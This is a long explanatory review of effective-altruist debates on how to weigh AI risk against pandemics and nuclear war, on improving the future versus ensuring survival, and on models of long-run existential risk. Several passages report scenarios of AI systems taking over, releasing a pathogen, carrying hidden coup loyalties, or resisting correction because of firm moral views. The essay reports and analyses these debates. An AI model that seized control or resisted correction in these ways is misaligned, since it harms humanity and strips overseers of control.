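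Campos then argued that a danger depending on secret knowledge will probably remain unlikely, so nobody should give it much weight. A commenter replied that the secret might leak, or that a dangerous technology might become obvious to everyone in 2035, and Campos conceded the point.

How much the lack of published scenarios should count depends on how often experts would publish one. If someone starts with a 50% probability that a credible scenario exists, the lack of a published one should lower that to about 9% if experts would publish such a scenario 90% of the time, but only to about 44% if they would publish it 20% of the time. It never raises the probability, so anyone who believes in the danger still needs other evidence for it.

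The same dispute came up in *Ajeya's Quick takes* (2025), a page of short posts by Cotra. David Thorstad wrote that he had struggled to get anyone to tell him what biological catastrophe they feared, and had not found the answers plausible. A colleague of Cotra's who works on biosecurity offered a public example, mirror life, which means organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules. Our immune systems might fail to recognise these organisms. The example meets Campos's request for a scenario, but not the request for probabilities.

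Secrecy may also affect which careers people choose. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* suggests that effective altruists favour AI partly because there are few good routes into work on the worst biological threats, and partly because the case that those threats could end humanity has not been very compelling. The post attributes the lack of routes largely to worries about infohazards, and suggests that they may also have weakened the public case.

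### Where AI and the other risks overlap

AI may make pandemics more dangerous. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that AI will speed up science in general, so people will learn how to make deadlier pathogens even if AI systems refuse to help with weapons. The post claims that nobody can yet make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but that humanity will probably know how within a hundred years. If AI packed a century of progress into a decade, the danger would arrive by 2036. A sufficiently powerful AI might then remove the danger, but only by taking control of the relevant science. Shortening the dangerous period would leave researchers less time to make that AI safe.

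Readers disputed several steps. One replied that AI would also speed up the means of managing dangerous research. Another compared biology with computer security, where Mythos, a recent AI model, can find flaws for attackers to exploit, but defenders who get the model first can fix them before anyone attacks. A third doubted that biology would work the same way, because defenders might have to protect almost every ecosystem on Earth. Someone else suggested steering AI towards tasks such as detecting outbreaks, rather than just speeding up or slowing down its development. None of them estimated how much AI has raised pandemic risk so far.

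These links make it hard to estimate each risk separately. Cotra put existential risk from AI at 20–30% and from biological causes at 1–3%, and a reader asked where she counted biological catastrophes that involve AI. She was relying on a colleague's estimate, and guessed that the biological figure included people misusing AI to make weapons but left out an AI that released a pathogen to take over. Defences against pandemics would help in that case too, so her figures understated their value, though she thought not by much. Preventing the misuse of AI would also make pandemics less likely.

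Nuclear risk is connected to AI as well. Matt Sharp imagined a nuclear-armed state attacking a rival because it believes the rival is about to deploy AGI. Campos accepted that this might happen, but replied that someone looking for the best way to influence AGI would rarely end up in nuclear weapons policy. This may be good advice for a graduate who could enter either field, but it is less helpful to an arms control negotiator with twenty years' experience, whose best chance of influencing AGI may be their current job.

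Part of this disagreement is about what counts as working on AI. Campos and Ace include earning money to give away, building political influence, studying psychology, writing fiction about AGI and designing websites for organisations such as 80,000 Hours. Stefan Schubert said these were better described as careers that can help reduce AI risk than as "AI-related" careers, and Campos agreed. Anyone who defines AI work by its effects should also include any nuclear diplomacy that makes a war over AGI less likely. That definition makes it easier to agree that longtermists should work on AI, but it also means the advice rules out much less.

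### Specialists and borrowed opinions

Shlomi thought someone very well suited to nuclear work might reduce existential risk more by staying in that field than by moving to AI. Campos and Ace considered such cases rare because AI work needs so many different skills. They thought even most longtermists with biology backgrounds should move to AI if they wanted to do the most good.

In 2025, Cotra gave almost the opposite advice to generalists, such as people who are good at running projects or writing. She thought AI was a much larger risk than pandemics but suggested that some of them switch to biosecurity, because fewer people worked on it and it had straightforward work to do, such as improving pathogen detection and stockpiling protective equipment. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* similarly recommends biosecurity to the next three to five entrepreneurial people who are undecided between it and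 AI. Both recommendations are compatible with thinking that AI is the largest risk.

A reader objected that Cotra had compared only the chances of catastrophe and left out the good that AI might do. She replied that the potential benefits were a strong reason to choose AI for anyone well placed to increase them. But most generalists in the field were working on AI takeover or ordinary misuse, so she thought it fair to compare their work directly with preventing pandemics. Her reply limits what Campos's claim about AI's benefits can justify, because someone who works only on preventing an AI catastrophe can't also claim credit for making a good future better.

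Many people in these debates rely on other people's estimates. One commenter told Campos that their views on AI were a rough mixture of published forecasts and surveys. Campos replied that very few effective altruists have a strong view of their own about both advanced AI and biological risk, and that it is harder to make a claim as strong as his when relying on others. Campos himself deferred almost completely to another researcher, Luisa Rodriguez, on how many survivors humanity would need to recover, although he thought his case against biological risk was most likely to fail if that number was far above 1,000 or if a collapse was very likely to be permanent. Someone who combines an AI researcher's figure with a biologist's also has to assume that both used the same definitions and were equally cautious.

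### Whether short timelines make other causes pointless

If AGI comes soon, there is less time for another catastrophe to happen first. One longtermist illustrated this with a constant 0.5% chance of nuclear conflict each year. The chance of a conflict before AGI is then 22% if AGI is 50 years away (1 − 0.995⁵⁰), but only 7% if it is 15 years away. If rivalry over AI doubled the yearly risk as AGI approached, the figure for 15 years would rise to 14%.

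Short AGI timelines reduce the value of slow projects much more than that of fast ones. A disarmament campaign that halved the yearly risk of conflict after ten years of work would cut the chance of a conflict before AGI by about eight percentage points if AGI were 50 years away, but by only about one if it were 15 years away. A crisis hotline that halved the yearly risk for the next five years and then stopped working would cut that chance by about one percentage point in both cases.

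The campaign may also keep some of its value after AGI arrives. Another longtermist thought it at least 50% likely, but far from 99%, that AGI would change the world so much that earlier work on other causes no longer mattered. People who campaigned for democracy or the abolition of slavery before the Industrial Revolution, for instance, did good that lasted through it.

In 2025, researchers writing about AI and other causes responded to a stronger claim they had heard from workers and potential funders, that AI makes work on other causes nearly useless. Some people expect friendly AI to solve the other problems anyway. The researchers replied that a lack of intelligence may not be what is holding up a solution. We already have excellent treatments for HIV, but political decisions in the United States have removed the funding and clinics that delivered them. In some causes, such as animal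 welfare but not malaria, opponents will have AI too. Farming companies could use it to make factory farms more profitable. And if AI will soon solve everything, it should presumably solve AI safety too, so the argument also counts against working on that now.

One reader thought the researchers were too pessimistic about farming, because AI might design cheap meat substitutes and investors might build the factories within a couple of years. The researchers agreed that building the factories would not be much of an obstacle, but still expected social and legal resistance to slow the change.

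Other people argue that a hostile AI would kill everyone and make other achievements worthless. But a 10% chance of such a catastrophe reduces the expected value of work whose benefits come later by only about a tenth, and that of work that helps people now by less. One reader noted that an insecticidal bednet lasts about three years, so most of its benefits should arrive before AGI on all but the shortest timelines.

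A more cautious argument is that AI will change the world so unpredictably that people working on other causes should save their money and wait. The researchers warned that a field will lose its experts if it pauses, and that the same uncertainty affects plans to make AI safe. They also noted that in 1951 Bertrand Russell expected nuclear weapons to lead to human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government by the end of the century. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional weapons remained important.

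A critic replied that this missed the best reason for putting AI first, which is that work on other causes may keep most of its value and still do less good than work on AI. The researchers answered that they had deliberately left that comparison aside, and that AI could also make some other projects more valuable. Restricting the sale of ingredients for biological weapons, for example, may achieve little while few people know how to use them, but much more if AI spreads that knowledge. The critic doubted that there were many such cases. Still, short timelines can favour work on other causes, although showing that this work isn't useless doesn't show that it does as much good as work on AI.

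People who work on AI also have to decide which arrival date for AGI to plan for. The research organisation Forethought does not think it obvious that work achieves more if AGI comes early. Its note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of each date from how much good a strategy would do if that date were right. For example, someone who gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving within five years should plan mainly for that case only if their work would do more than three times as much good in it as it would otherwise.

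### From important to overwhelmingly important

*What is most confusing to you about AI stuff?* (Clarke, 2021) invited questions from effective altruists who don't spend most of their time on AI. One respondent, Mauricio, had noticed that many people argue that AI is important but act as if it were overwhelmingly important, and asked what justified the stronger view. A commenter called jooke made a similar objection to Campos and Ace, that AGI could radically change a cause such as global health without work on AGI being the best way to help that cause. Campos answered that if AGI will change everything, a person's effect on AGI is a good first estimate of their effect on any cause. This answer works only if people can influence AGI. A hurricane can also change everything in its path, but people there can do more by strengthening their houses than by trying to redirect it.

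The stronger view therefore depends on an assumption about tractability. Futerman gave the example of an AI risk that is 100 times as likely as a biological one but 10,000 times less tractable, which would make AI the worse choice. Thomas Kwa replied that tractability rarely differs by a factor of a hundred or more. This supports Campos if the risk from AI is hundreds of times larger. But it is only three times larger on Ord's figures and about ten times larger on Cotra's, so a difference in tractability well under a hundredfold, which Kwa's reply does not rule out, could reverse the order.

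Campos and Ace said that it would be hard to justify certainty that AGI is impossible. David Mears replied that he could reject their conclusion without being certain of that. If biological risk were 10% every century, and AI risk were 5% this century and 10% in each later one, he should work on biological risk now, provided that extra work achieved as much in both fields. Few longtermists would accept those numbers, but the example shows that the AI-first view needs an estimate of AI risk in the period that present work can affect.

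It also requires a good deal of trust in the model behind the estimate. MathiasKB accepted much of Campos's reasoning about particular risks but thought whatever matters most for the future will probably be something nobody has predicted. Campos replied that we must still act on our best estimates, and that about 5% of longtermists would be enough to explore other possibilities. He said donors don't give to a less effective charity just to hedge against being wrong about the Against Malaria Foundation. That comparison holds for a donor who already has a sound estimate of the gap between the options. Trials can show how well bednets work, but most of the evidence that AI is far ahead comes from the models MathiasKB distrusts.

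People can estimate the danger correctly and still not know how to reduce it. In a discussion of *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, one reader thought a problem was worth working on if it had a 1% chance of causing extinction in their lifetime and fewer than 500 people were working on it. Another replied that there must also be a good plan for reducing the problem, and that experts disagree about whether much of what passes for AI safety research helps. The researchers writing in 2025 went further, noting that people worried about AI had helped found and fund AI companies and might have brought the danger closer.

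Campos and Ace give different advice depending on how hard it is to make AGI safe. If nobody can align it, they say, longtermists should try to stop its development or look for a form of AGI that would do good anyway. If it will be safe by default, they should help it arrive as soon as possible under good governance. Two donors who agree that AI is overwhelmingly important could therefore fund opposing campaigns that largely cancel each other out.

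## Surviving the century or improving the future that follows

People who weigh AI against pandemics usually treat survival as the goal. Some longtermists think survival is not enough, because humanity could survive and still have a far worse future than it could have had. It might mistreat billions of conscious machines, for example, or let whichever company reached other star systems first keep them forever. These longtermists would put about as much effort into making a surviving civilisation better as into ensuring that it survives.

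### Survival multiplied by quality

William MacAskill developed this view in Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays that treats the expected value of the future as a product of two numbers:

> expected value of the future ≈ chance of surviving × value of the future if we survive

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) defines surviving as avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, whether or not that loss involves human extinction. MacAskill uses "flourishing" to mean the value of the future if we survive, measured as a share of the value of the best future we could feasibly reach.

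In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) illustrates the formula with an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10% of its potential, figures close to his own views. On a scale where 1 is the best feasible future, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Guaranteeing survival would raise that to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Guaranteeing that survivors reach the best future, without reducing the 20% risk, would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% of its potential would do as much good as guaranteeing survival.

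The factor of 36 is the odds of surviving (4 to 1) multiplied by the ratio of what survivors would miss to what they would achieve (9 to 1). It grows quickly as estimates become more optimistic about survival and more pessimistic about what follows. With a 99% chance of survival and survivors achieving 1% of what is possible, it is 9,801. But if humanity has an even chance of surviving, and survivors would achieve 80% of what is possible, there is four times as much to gain from survival as from improving the future that follows.

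These ratios compare complete solutions, which no donor can buy, so a donor needs to know what share of each gap a given sum would close. If $100 million closed 1% of the survival gap, the same sum spent on quality would have to raise the value of a surviving future from 10% to 10.025% to match it. Nobody has measured whether any project achieves this, and some projects might make the future worse.

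The gap can also grow without making work to improve the future more valuable. Suppose we discovered that the best feasible future was ten times better than we had thought, while the futures we were likely to get stayed the same. The value of a surviving future would fall from 10% to 1% of its potential, and the ratio would rise from 36 to 396. But a project that made likely futures slightly better would do as much good as before.

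MacAskill thinks tractability is the strongest argument against his view, and he claims only that work on flourishing is "in the same ballpark" as work on survival. He expects the wider world to neglect flourishing, because people already have a self-interested reason to prevent catastrophes that might kill them. He also thinks that a world that barely escapes extinction is likely to be badly coordinated. If such worlds were worth 5% of their potential instead of 10%, guaranteeing survival would add only 0.01, and the ratio would double to 72.

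### Whether survivors would reach a good future anyway

The 10% is the most disputable input. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives. Most of us would think that close to perfect, but a total utilitarian would say it achieved a tiny fraction of what was possible, because about 10²² star systems are within reach and a hundred billion people would need almost none of them.

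Other people think there is a limit to how good a future can be. Few of us would give up a utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, which suggests we think a utopia is already near that limit. If most surviving civilisations would get near it too, longtermists could concentrate on survival. *Beyond Existential Risk* objects that the limit would have to be low enough for most futures to approach it, yet high enough that today's world has not already done so. It also seems implausible that there is a limit to how bad a future can be. If only goodness has a limit, a civilisation that filled 10²² star systems with misery would be so bad that even a tiny chance of it could make human survival undesirable.

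Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would keep improving until they were close to ideal. But an immortal dictator might never try to improve his, or might avoid any argument that could change his mind. Even without a dictator, groups with different values might divide space between them, which would leave the future as a whole somewhere between worthless and ideal. Giving a slightly larger share to groups with better values would then improve the future without preventing any existential catastrophe.

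Reducing existential risk can make the future worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a century in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make the future 5% worse for as long as civilisation lasts. If a surviving future without that government is worth 1, refusing to form it gives an expected value of 0.99 and forming it gives 0.95. Someone who looked only at existential risk would form the government, which is the worse choice. This result depends on the 5% loss being permanent, and if the government would fall after a few centuries, forming it would be better for the long run.

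### Whether improvements last

Michelle Hutchinson, a longtermist, raised the problem of permanence in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (19 May 2026). She has a strong intuition that the effects of our actions fade as later events overwhelm them, often within years and especially over centuries, but preventing extinction looked to her like an exception. If she is right, the future may fall far short of its potential, and there may be little anyone can do about it now.

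MacAskill had answered this objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He argues that AGI could enable lock-in, an event whose effects on the world persist for an extremely long time. In the past, rulers died, their successors had other values, and rivals or new technology upset what the rulers had built. But a dominant government with AGI could train it to enforce a constitution, store copies in many places, and reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted from it. Leaders might also live indefinitely, or design successors who were certain to agree with them.

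A government could gain permanent control in stages. If it was secure for ten years, it could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible. In his personal judgement, about a third of the variation in how good the future might be will disappear this century, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover.

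Hutchinson accepted that AGI might make lock-in easier, since dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died. But she noted that technological breakthroughs have tended to shift the balance of power, and AGI would bring many of them at once. A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, another discussion of MacAskill's argument, doubted that one culture could dominate many star systems, because messages would travel too slowly to keep the systems from drifting apart. The AGI that MacAskill describes as an enforcer might not need those messages if each settlement had its own copy, but nobody knows whether such a system would stay stable for millions of years.

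Settling space might itself be a lock-in event. MacAskill thinks a group that holds a star system may be able to defend it against much stronger attackers, in which case the first division of territory could last indefinitely. OscarD, a commenter on Hutchinson's post, worried that bad values among the first settlers would therefore spoil much of the future. Hutchinson replied that later, faster ships might overtake the early ones, though a sudden burst of technological progress could change this.

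A campaign that wins a permanent change may also have only a temporary effect, because the change might have happened later anyway. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, gave the example of a European Union ban on keeping chickens in battery cages. Even if the ban lasted forever, farms might have given up cages without it, so he estimated that passing it would bring the change forward by only 3 to 10 years. Similarly, Ben Millwood pointed out that preventing extinction now only delays it unless the risk later falls to a very low level and stays there. People who expect the risk to fall this way often think that settling space will make humanity safe, and Millwood suggested that settling space might preserve our ideas and social structures just as well.

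Doubts about lock-in also weaken one of the main arguments for putting AI takeover first. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that AI systems that took over would probably keep civilisation going, even if they killed every human. If only the end of civilisation has lasting effects, there is therefore no long-run reason to prevent AI takeover. Anyone who wants to prevent it for long-run reasons must believe that we can predict whether an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, and so cannot easily dismiss similar predictions about a dictatorship and a democracy as hopeless.

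One could reply that human-led futures would resemble one another far more than any would resemble an AI-led future. MacAskill answers that human-led futures probably also differ enormously in value. How much they differ determines whether preventing a human dictatorship could be as valuable as preventing AI takeover.

### A longer list of causes

MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) called for work beyond traditional AI safety. He described many neglected problems in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), but warned that he had not examined the ideas deeply and that many could be misguided or even harmful.

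One danger is AI-enabled coups. A leader could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse an unlawful order, with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Developers could build in loyalties that nobody else could detect, or a small group could gain exclusive access to AI that excels at strategy or cyberattacks. MacAskill suggests requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, limiting even senior executives' access to these systems, and buying military AI from several suppliers.

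Another problem is how to treat digital minds. MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, because they could multiply faster than people and live in far more environments. If some of them are conscious and people own them as they own software today, this could harm most of the beings who ever live. But if each had a vote, they would soon outnumber human voters and control society. MacAskill says he has no good answer, and wants people to start discussing economic and political rights for AI as well as its welfare. He also warns that granting too many rights too early could increase the risk of losing control of AI.

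The character of AI systems matters for similar reasons. Many safety researchers aim for corrigibility, meaning that an AI lets people correct or stop it. MacAskill would also like AI systems to have good values of their own, so that they push back when a leader's aims are narrow or cruel. If such systems took over anyway, they might build something worthwhile. But he acknowledges that the two aims can conflict, because an AI with firm moral views might resist correction.

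Space governance is on the list partly because the sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. A country or company that captured much of it could outgrow every rival without fighting a war. MacAskill would delay large-scale space settlement, or add clauses to new treaties requiring international agreement for claims beyond the solar system. A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* objected that space governance had so far looked very intractable, and worried that Forethought had a very specific picture of life after AGI and might not be hearing enough criticism of it.

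Like some critics of the AI-first view, MacAskill also wants to prevent wars and pandemics that would leave survivors, because they could destroy democracies and make the surviving culture less trusting and less open-minded. A shorter overview, Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, focuses on six areas, including AI that helps people reason, coordinate and make decisions, and the governance of projects to build superintelligence.

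Some work to improve the long-term future, such as preventing a permanent dictatorship, also counts as reducing existential risk, even though MacAskill lists work on concentrated power among the ways to improve flourishing. People who agree about which projects to fund may therefore disagree about whether those projects reduce existential risk. The disagreement is more substantial for projects that would make a good future somewhat better, such as setting fairer rules for dividing up outer space.

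*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds the essays' main argument surprisingly robust but their discussion of how the future will go often too speculative.

### Why longtermists talk less about extinction

Hutchinson wrote the post mainly to explain why, over the previous ten years, many longtermists had shifted their focus from events that would kill everyone to dangers such as extreme power concentration.

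Besides progress in alignment, she pointed to the pace of AI development. If AI went from nearly useless to superintelligent within days, people would have little chance to take control of it. If the change took much longer, governments could adapt. AI has improved steadily and fairly fast, which gives ambitious people time to plan a power grab but may not give governments enough time to prevent one. She also thought the US federal government was unusually opposed to AI safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers than people might have expected.

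Hutchinson suspected that some people had changed their minds for reasons that had little to do with the size of the danger. For example, the turnover on OpenAI's board had made the ambitions of some AI leaders much more vivid. American politics had become more tribal, so protecting democracy felt urgent. Longtermists were also working with more people who cared little about the distant future and found a power grab easier to believe in than extinction, which gave longtermists a reason to emphasise power grabs. She was inclined to rank non-extinction risks somewhat higher than before, but worried that she was partly following the people around her.

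Other longtermists questioned the trend. Tobias Häberli agreed that the emphasis had shifted over the previous two years, but thought effective altruists had been unusually focused on extinction just before that. Jordan Arel suggested that many people who worked on extinction had stopped calling themselves longtermists, which would change the average view among longtermists even if nobody had changed their mind.

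MacAskill offered some evidence for the shift from a survey he ran at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026. He asked people to imagine assigning a highly capable person who could work productively on anything, and to rank nine areas by priority. These were the combined results:

| Rank | Area |
|---|---|
| 1 | AI-enabled concentration of human power |
| 2 | Misaligned AI that seeks power |
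| 3 (tied) | AI's effect on knowledge, coordination and decisions |
| 3 (tied) | Governance after AGI |
| 5 | Biological risk |
| 6 | AI character |
| 7 | AI wellbeing and rights |
| 8 | Acausal trade (cooperation without any contact) |
| 9 | Space governance |

Only 16 people responded, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical even of the people at the summit. One survey can't show how priorities have changed. The question was about one extra person working on a cause, so respondents may have put power concentration first because few people work on it, even if they thought misaligned AI was the greater danger. They ranked space governance last, despite its prominence in MacAskill's essays.

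### Whether AI takeover means extinction

MacAskill told Hutchinson that AI safety was not really about extinction. He put the chance that an event by 2100 would stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at under 1%, and the chance that one would meaningfully affect the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation at more than 50%. He lowered the second figure somewhat for events whose effects we could predict, but not enough to change his conclusion.

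These numbers are compatible with his 80% chance of survival, because most of the remaining 20% could come from AI takeover. He expects that AI systems would spread through space in essentially every case where they took control, so he sees AI safety as a question of who should guide the future.

Which kind of event matters more depends on the two probabilities, how large a "meaningful" effect is, and whether anyone can influence it. A 1% chance of losing everything reduces the future's expected value by 1%. A 50% chance of an event that changes the future's value by a fifth puts ten times as much at stake, but if the event changes it by a thousandth, it puts only a twentieth as much at stake.

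MacAskill also thinks people would probably survive an AI takeover. When other readers questioned this, he estimated that if AI disempowered humanity, the chance of humanity still existing after 2100 would be more than 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. He argued that a powerful AI would need only a tiny share of its resources to keep people alive, since our whole civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources. Humanity could survive even if only a few AI systems cared slightly about it, he suggested. They might want to keep a promise, study people scientifically or preserve them out of nostalgia.

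This argument is most convincing once the AI systems are securely in control. During the takeover itself, they might find it easier to kill people who could resist, or to destroy the conditions people need to live. Tristan Katz found the arguments that extinction was the most likely result of disempowerment quite compelling. Linch mostly agreed with MacAskill but expected an extreme death toll, and thought that under 5% and over 95% of people dying were both more plausible than something like 35%.

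Jari also questioned the 1% figure, arguing that someone might create mirror life before AGI arrives and that the next 75 years could bring other technologies that make it much easier to destroy the world. MacAskill's low estimate relies partly on his belief that if a biological catastrophe killed every human, another intelligent species would probably evolve and build its own civilisation.

Whether people survive an AI takeover may matter much less to a longtermist's ranking than it does to everyone alive. If AI systems would settle the galaxy whether or not people survived, a small human population left on Earth would account for very little of the future's total value. The ranking depends far more on what the AI systems would do with the rest of the galaxy. Preventing takeover has little long-run value if they would create something nearly as good as a human civilisation could, but more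 value than is usually estimated if they would fill space with suffering.

### Other civilisations might take our place

Longtermists usually assume that if humanity died out, its part of the universe would stay empty. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill puts the chance that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation at more than 50%, provided most other mammals survived. Even if no other species on Earth did so, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. On these figures, the chance that it stays empty is about one in four (50% × 50%). If the replacements would be as good as we would have been, preventing extinction is therefore worth about 75% less than the usual assumption implies.

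A longtermist writing in early 2025 reached a similar figure by considering aliens alone. The writer estimated that other civilisations would eventually use 84% of the resources humanity left behind and create about 90% as much value from them as humanity would have, replacing roughly 75% of the lost value. In the writer's model, with an even chance of aligning AI, this lowered the value of work on nuclear and biological extinction from 56% of that of the best AI work to 14%.

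The argument assumes that intelligence would evolve again or that aliens would reach us, and nobody has observed either. It also assumes that other civilisations would be about as good as ours. That may be a reasonable default for people who know nothing about them, but someone who thinks humanity is unusually kind or cruel should reject it. The argument also has less force for anyone who cares specifically about humanity. JKM (2026), in *Longtermist EA’s Hidden Human Bias*, argues that longtermists have overemphasised human survival because they implicitly give humans a special status, contrary to their own commitment to impartiality.

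If another civilisation could replace humanity, the case for preventing AI takeover is stronger relative to other extinction risks. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave Earth and the surrounding stars free for another civilisation. AI systems that took over could keep those resources for themselves, which might prevent a better civilisation from using them. One writer concluded in 2025 that if we fail to align AI, it may be valuable to stop it from spreading through space.

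The effect is large enough to reverse the result of the worked example based on Ord's estimates, in which the pandemic project did 1.67 times as much good as the AI project. Suppose the pandemic would kill everyone and AI systems that took over would create nothing of value. Cutting the benefit of the pandemic project by 75% would then mean the AI project did 2.4 times as much good. But if the civilisations that replaced us would be only half as good as ours, the right discount would be 37.5%, and the two projects would be almost level.

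## Doubts about the long-run calculation, and the claims of other causes

Estimates of a vast future depend on the world surviving for a very long time after it avoids one catastrophe. Many longtermists also think the present century is extremely dangerous. Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. If later centuries are just as dangerous, humanity will probably die out fairly soon, even if we prevent one catastrophe now. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), calculated how this affects the value of reducing existential risk.

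### The value of one safer century

Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth the same amount, v, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. (To keep the model simple, Thorstad treats every existential catastrophe as extinction.) The chance of surviving two centuries is (1 − r)², the chance of surviving three is (1 − r)³, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

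> v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. A world that survives gets this century's value, v, plus the expected value of everything afterwards, v(1 − r) ÷ r, which together come to v ÷ r. The gain is:

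> f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, because a higher risk means more danger to remove but less of a future to save. If v is the value of one century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 0.1v, and removing it entirely gains only v. A reduction of a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Taking one point off a 20% risk gains 0.05v, while taking one point off a 2% risk gains 0.5v.

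Thorstad then tried to restore the astronomical figures by using more generous assumptions. In one version, each century is worth more than the last. A 10% cut in a 20% risk then gains 0.5v if value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, 4.5v if it grows with the square of that number, and 60.5v if it grows with the cube, as it might if settlers spread through space in all directions at a steady speed. But at a risk of 0.2% a century, the gains are 50v, about 50,000v and about 75 million v, so growth adds far more value to the cut if the risk is low to begin with. In another version, the project lowers the risk in every future century. If the risk starts at 20%, cutting it by a tenth forever gains only five-ninths of v, and cutting it by nine-tenths gains 45v.

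These are still large benefits. A century with 10 billion people contains a trillion years of life. If $10 billion removed 0.01% of a century's risk, it would add 100 million of those years at $100 each, which is close to the $110 per healthy year that the blogger's 2026 figures imply for global health charities. The reader who arrived at $10,000 assumed that the protection lasted only one year. Constant risk therefore removes the enormous lead that existential risk work seemed to have, but it doesn't show that global health is the better cause. The comparison then depends on how much risk the money removes and for how long.

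### The time of perils

Reducing existential risk regains its lead over other causes if the danger is temporary. The time of perils is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through this period. The astronomer Carl Sagan described such a period as a stage that many civilisations might pass through after they gain the power to destroy themselves and before they learn to limit that power.

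Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. A world that survives this century can then expect about 10,000 more centuries of value, or 10,000v. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, raises the chance of survival by two percentage points and so gains 2% × 10,000v = 200v. The same cut gained 0.1v under a constant 20% risk, one two-thousandth as much.

The general formula in *High risk, low reward* allows the dangerous period to last for N centuries. If S is the value of the safe future that follows, the gain from cutting this century's risk is:

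> f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

The first part can never exceed v, so any astronomical value must come from the second. The table gives the gain from a 10% cut when the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period. The figures for a single century follow from the formula, and Thorstad calculated the others.

| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
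|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

The danger must therefore end soon, and the later risk must be tiny. Thorstad compares two patients who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. If the danger lasts a weekend, the patient should spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the patient will almost certainly die whatever the doctors do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

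Some well-known calculations rest on an unstated assumption that the future will be safe. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, which allows 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. On those figures, raising the chance of reaching that future by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives. But if each century carried a 20% risk, the chance of lasting a billion years would be practically zero. Raising it to even a millionth of a percentage point would require cutting the average risk per century from 20% to about one in a million. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, describes three mistakes that inflate the value of reducing existential risk, including confusing the risk over the whole period with the risk per century.

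### Whether the danger will pass

Longtermists usually say that existential risk is high because technology has become so powerful. Technology will presumably become more powerful, which suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who expects risk to fall by a factor of 2,000, from 20% to 0.01%, needs to explain what will bring it down and keep it down.

Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague and considers a specific example, international unity. A country with 5% of the world's people might care only about its own citizens. If it came to care about everyone, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction, a big improvement but far short of a factor of 2,000. More patient governments would help too, though voters might reject a government much more patient than they are. The arithmetic about unity isn't decisive, because twenty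 times as much concern need not reduce the risk twentyfold. The risk could fall much further if a few cheap precautions removed most of the danger, or hardly at all if nobody knew what to do.

A 2020 economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a clearer mechanism. In the model, existential risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people grow richer, an extra car or holiday matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a society that divides its resources well shifts more workers and research into safety over time. Under some conditions, risk rises for a while and then falls exponentially towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he doubts that consumption causes most of the danger. The risk of an engineered pandemic, for example, comes from advances in biology rather than from people buying more goods.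 Research meant to improve safety can also advance dangerous technology, as a system for deflecting asteroids could be used to steer one towards Earth. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, while each country has a reason to leave that spending to others.

Settling space would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are unlikely to devastate two planets at once. But Ord put all natural risks together at about one in 10,000 over the next century, a very small part of his one-in-six estimate for total existential risk. A hostile superintelligence that controlled Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars, and so could people carrying a pathogen. The distances between stars might give later settlers years of warning, but humanity would need many millennia to spread that far.

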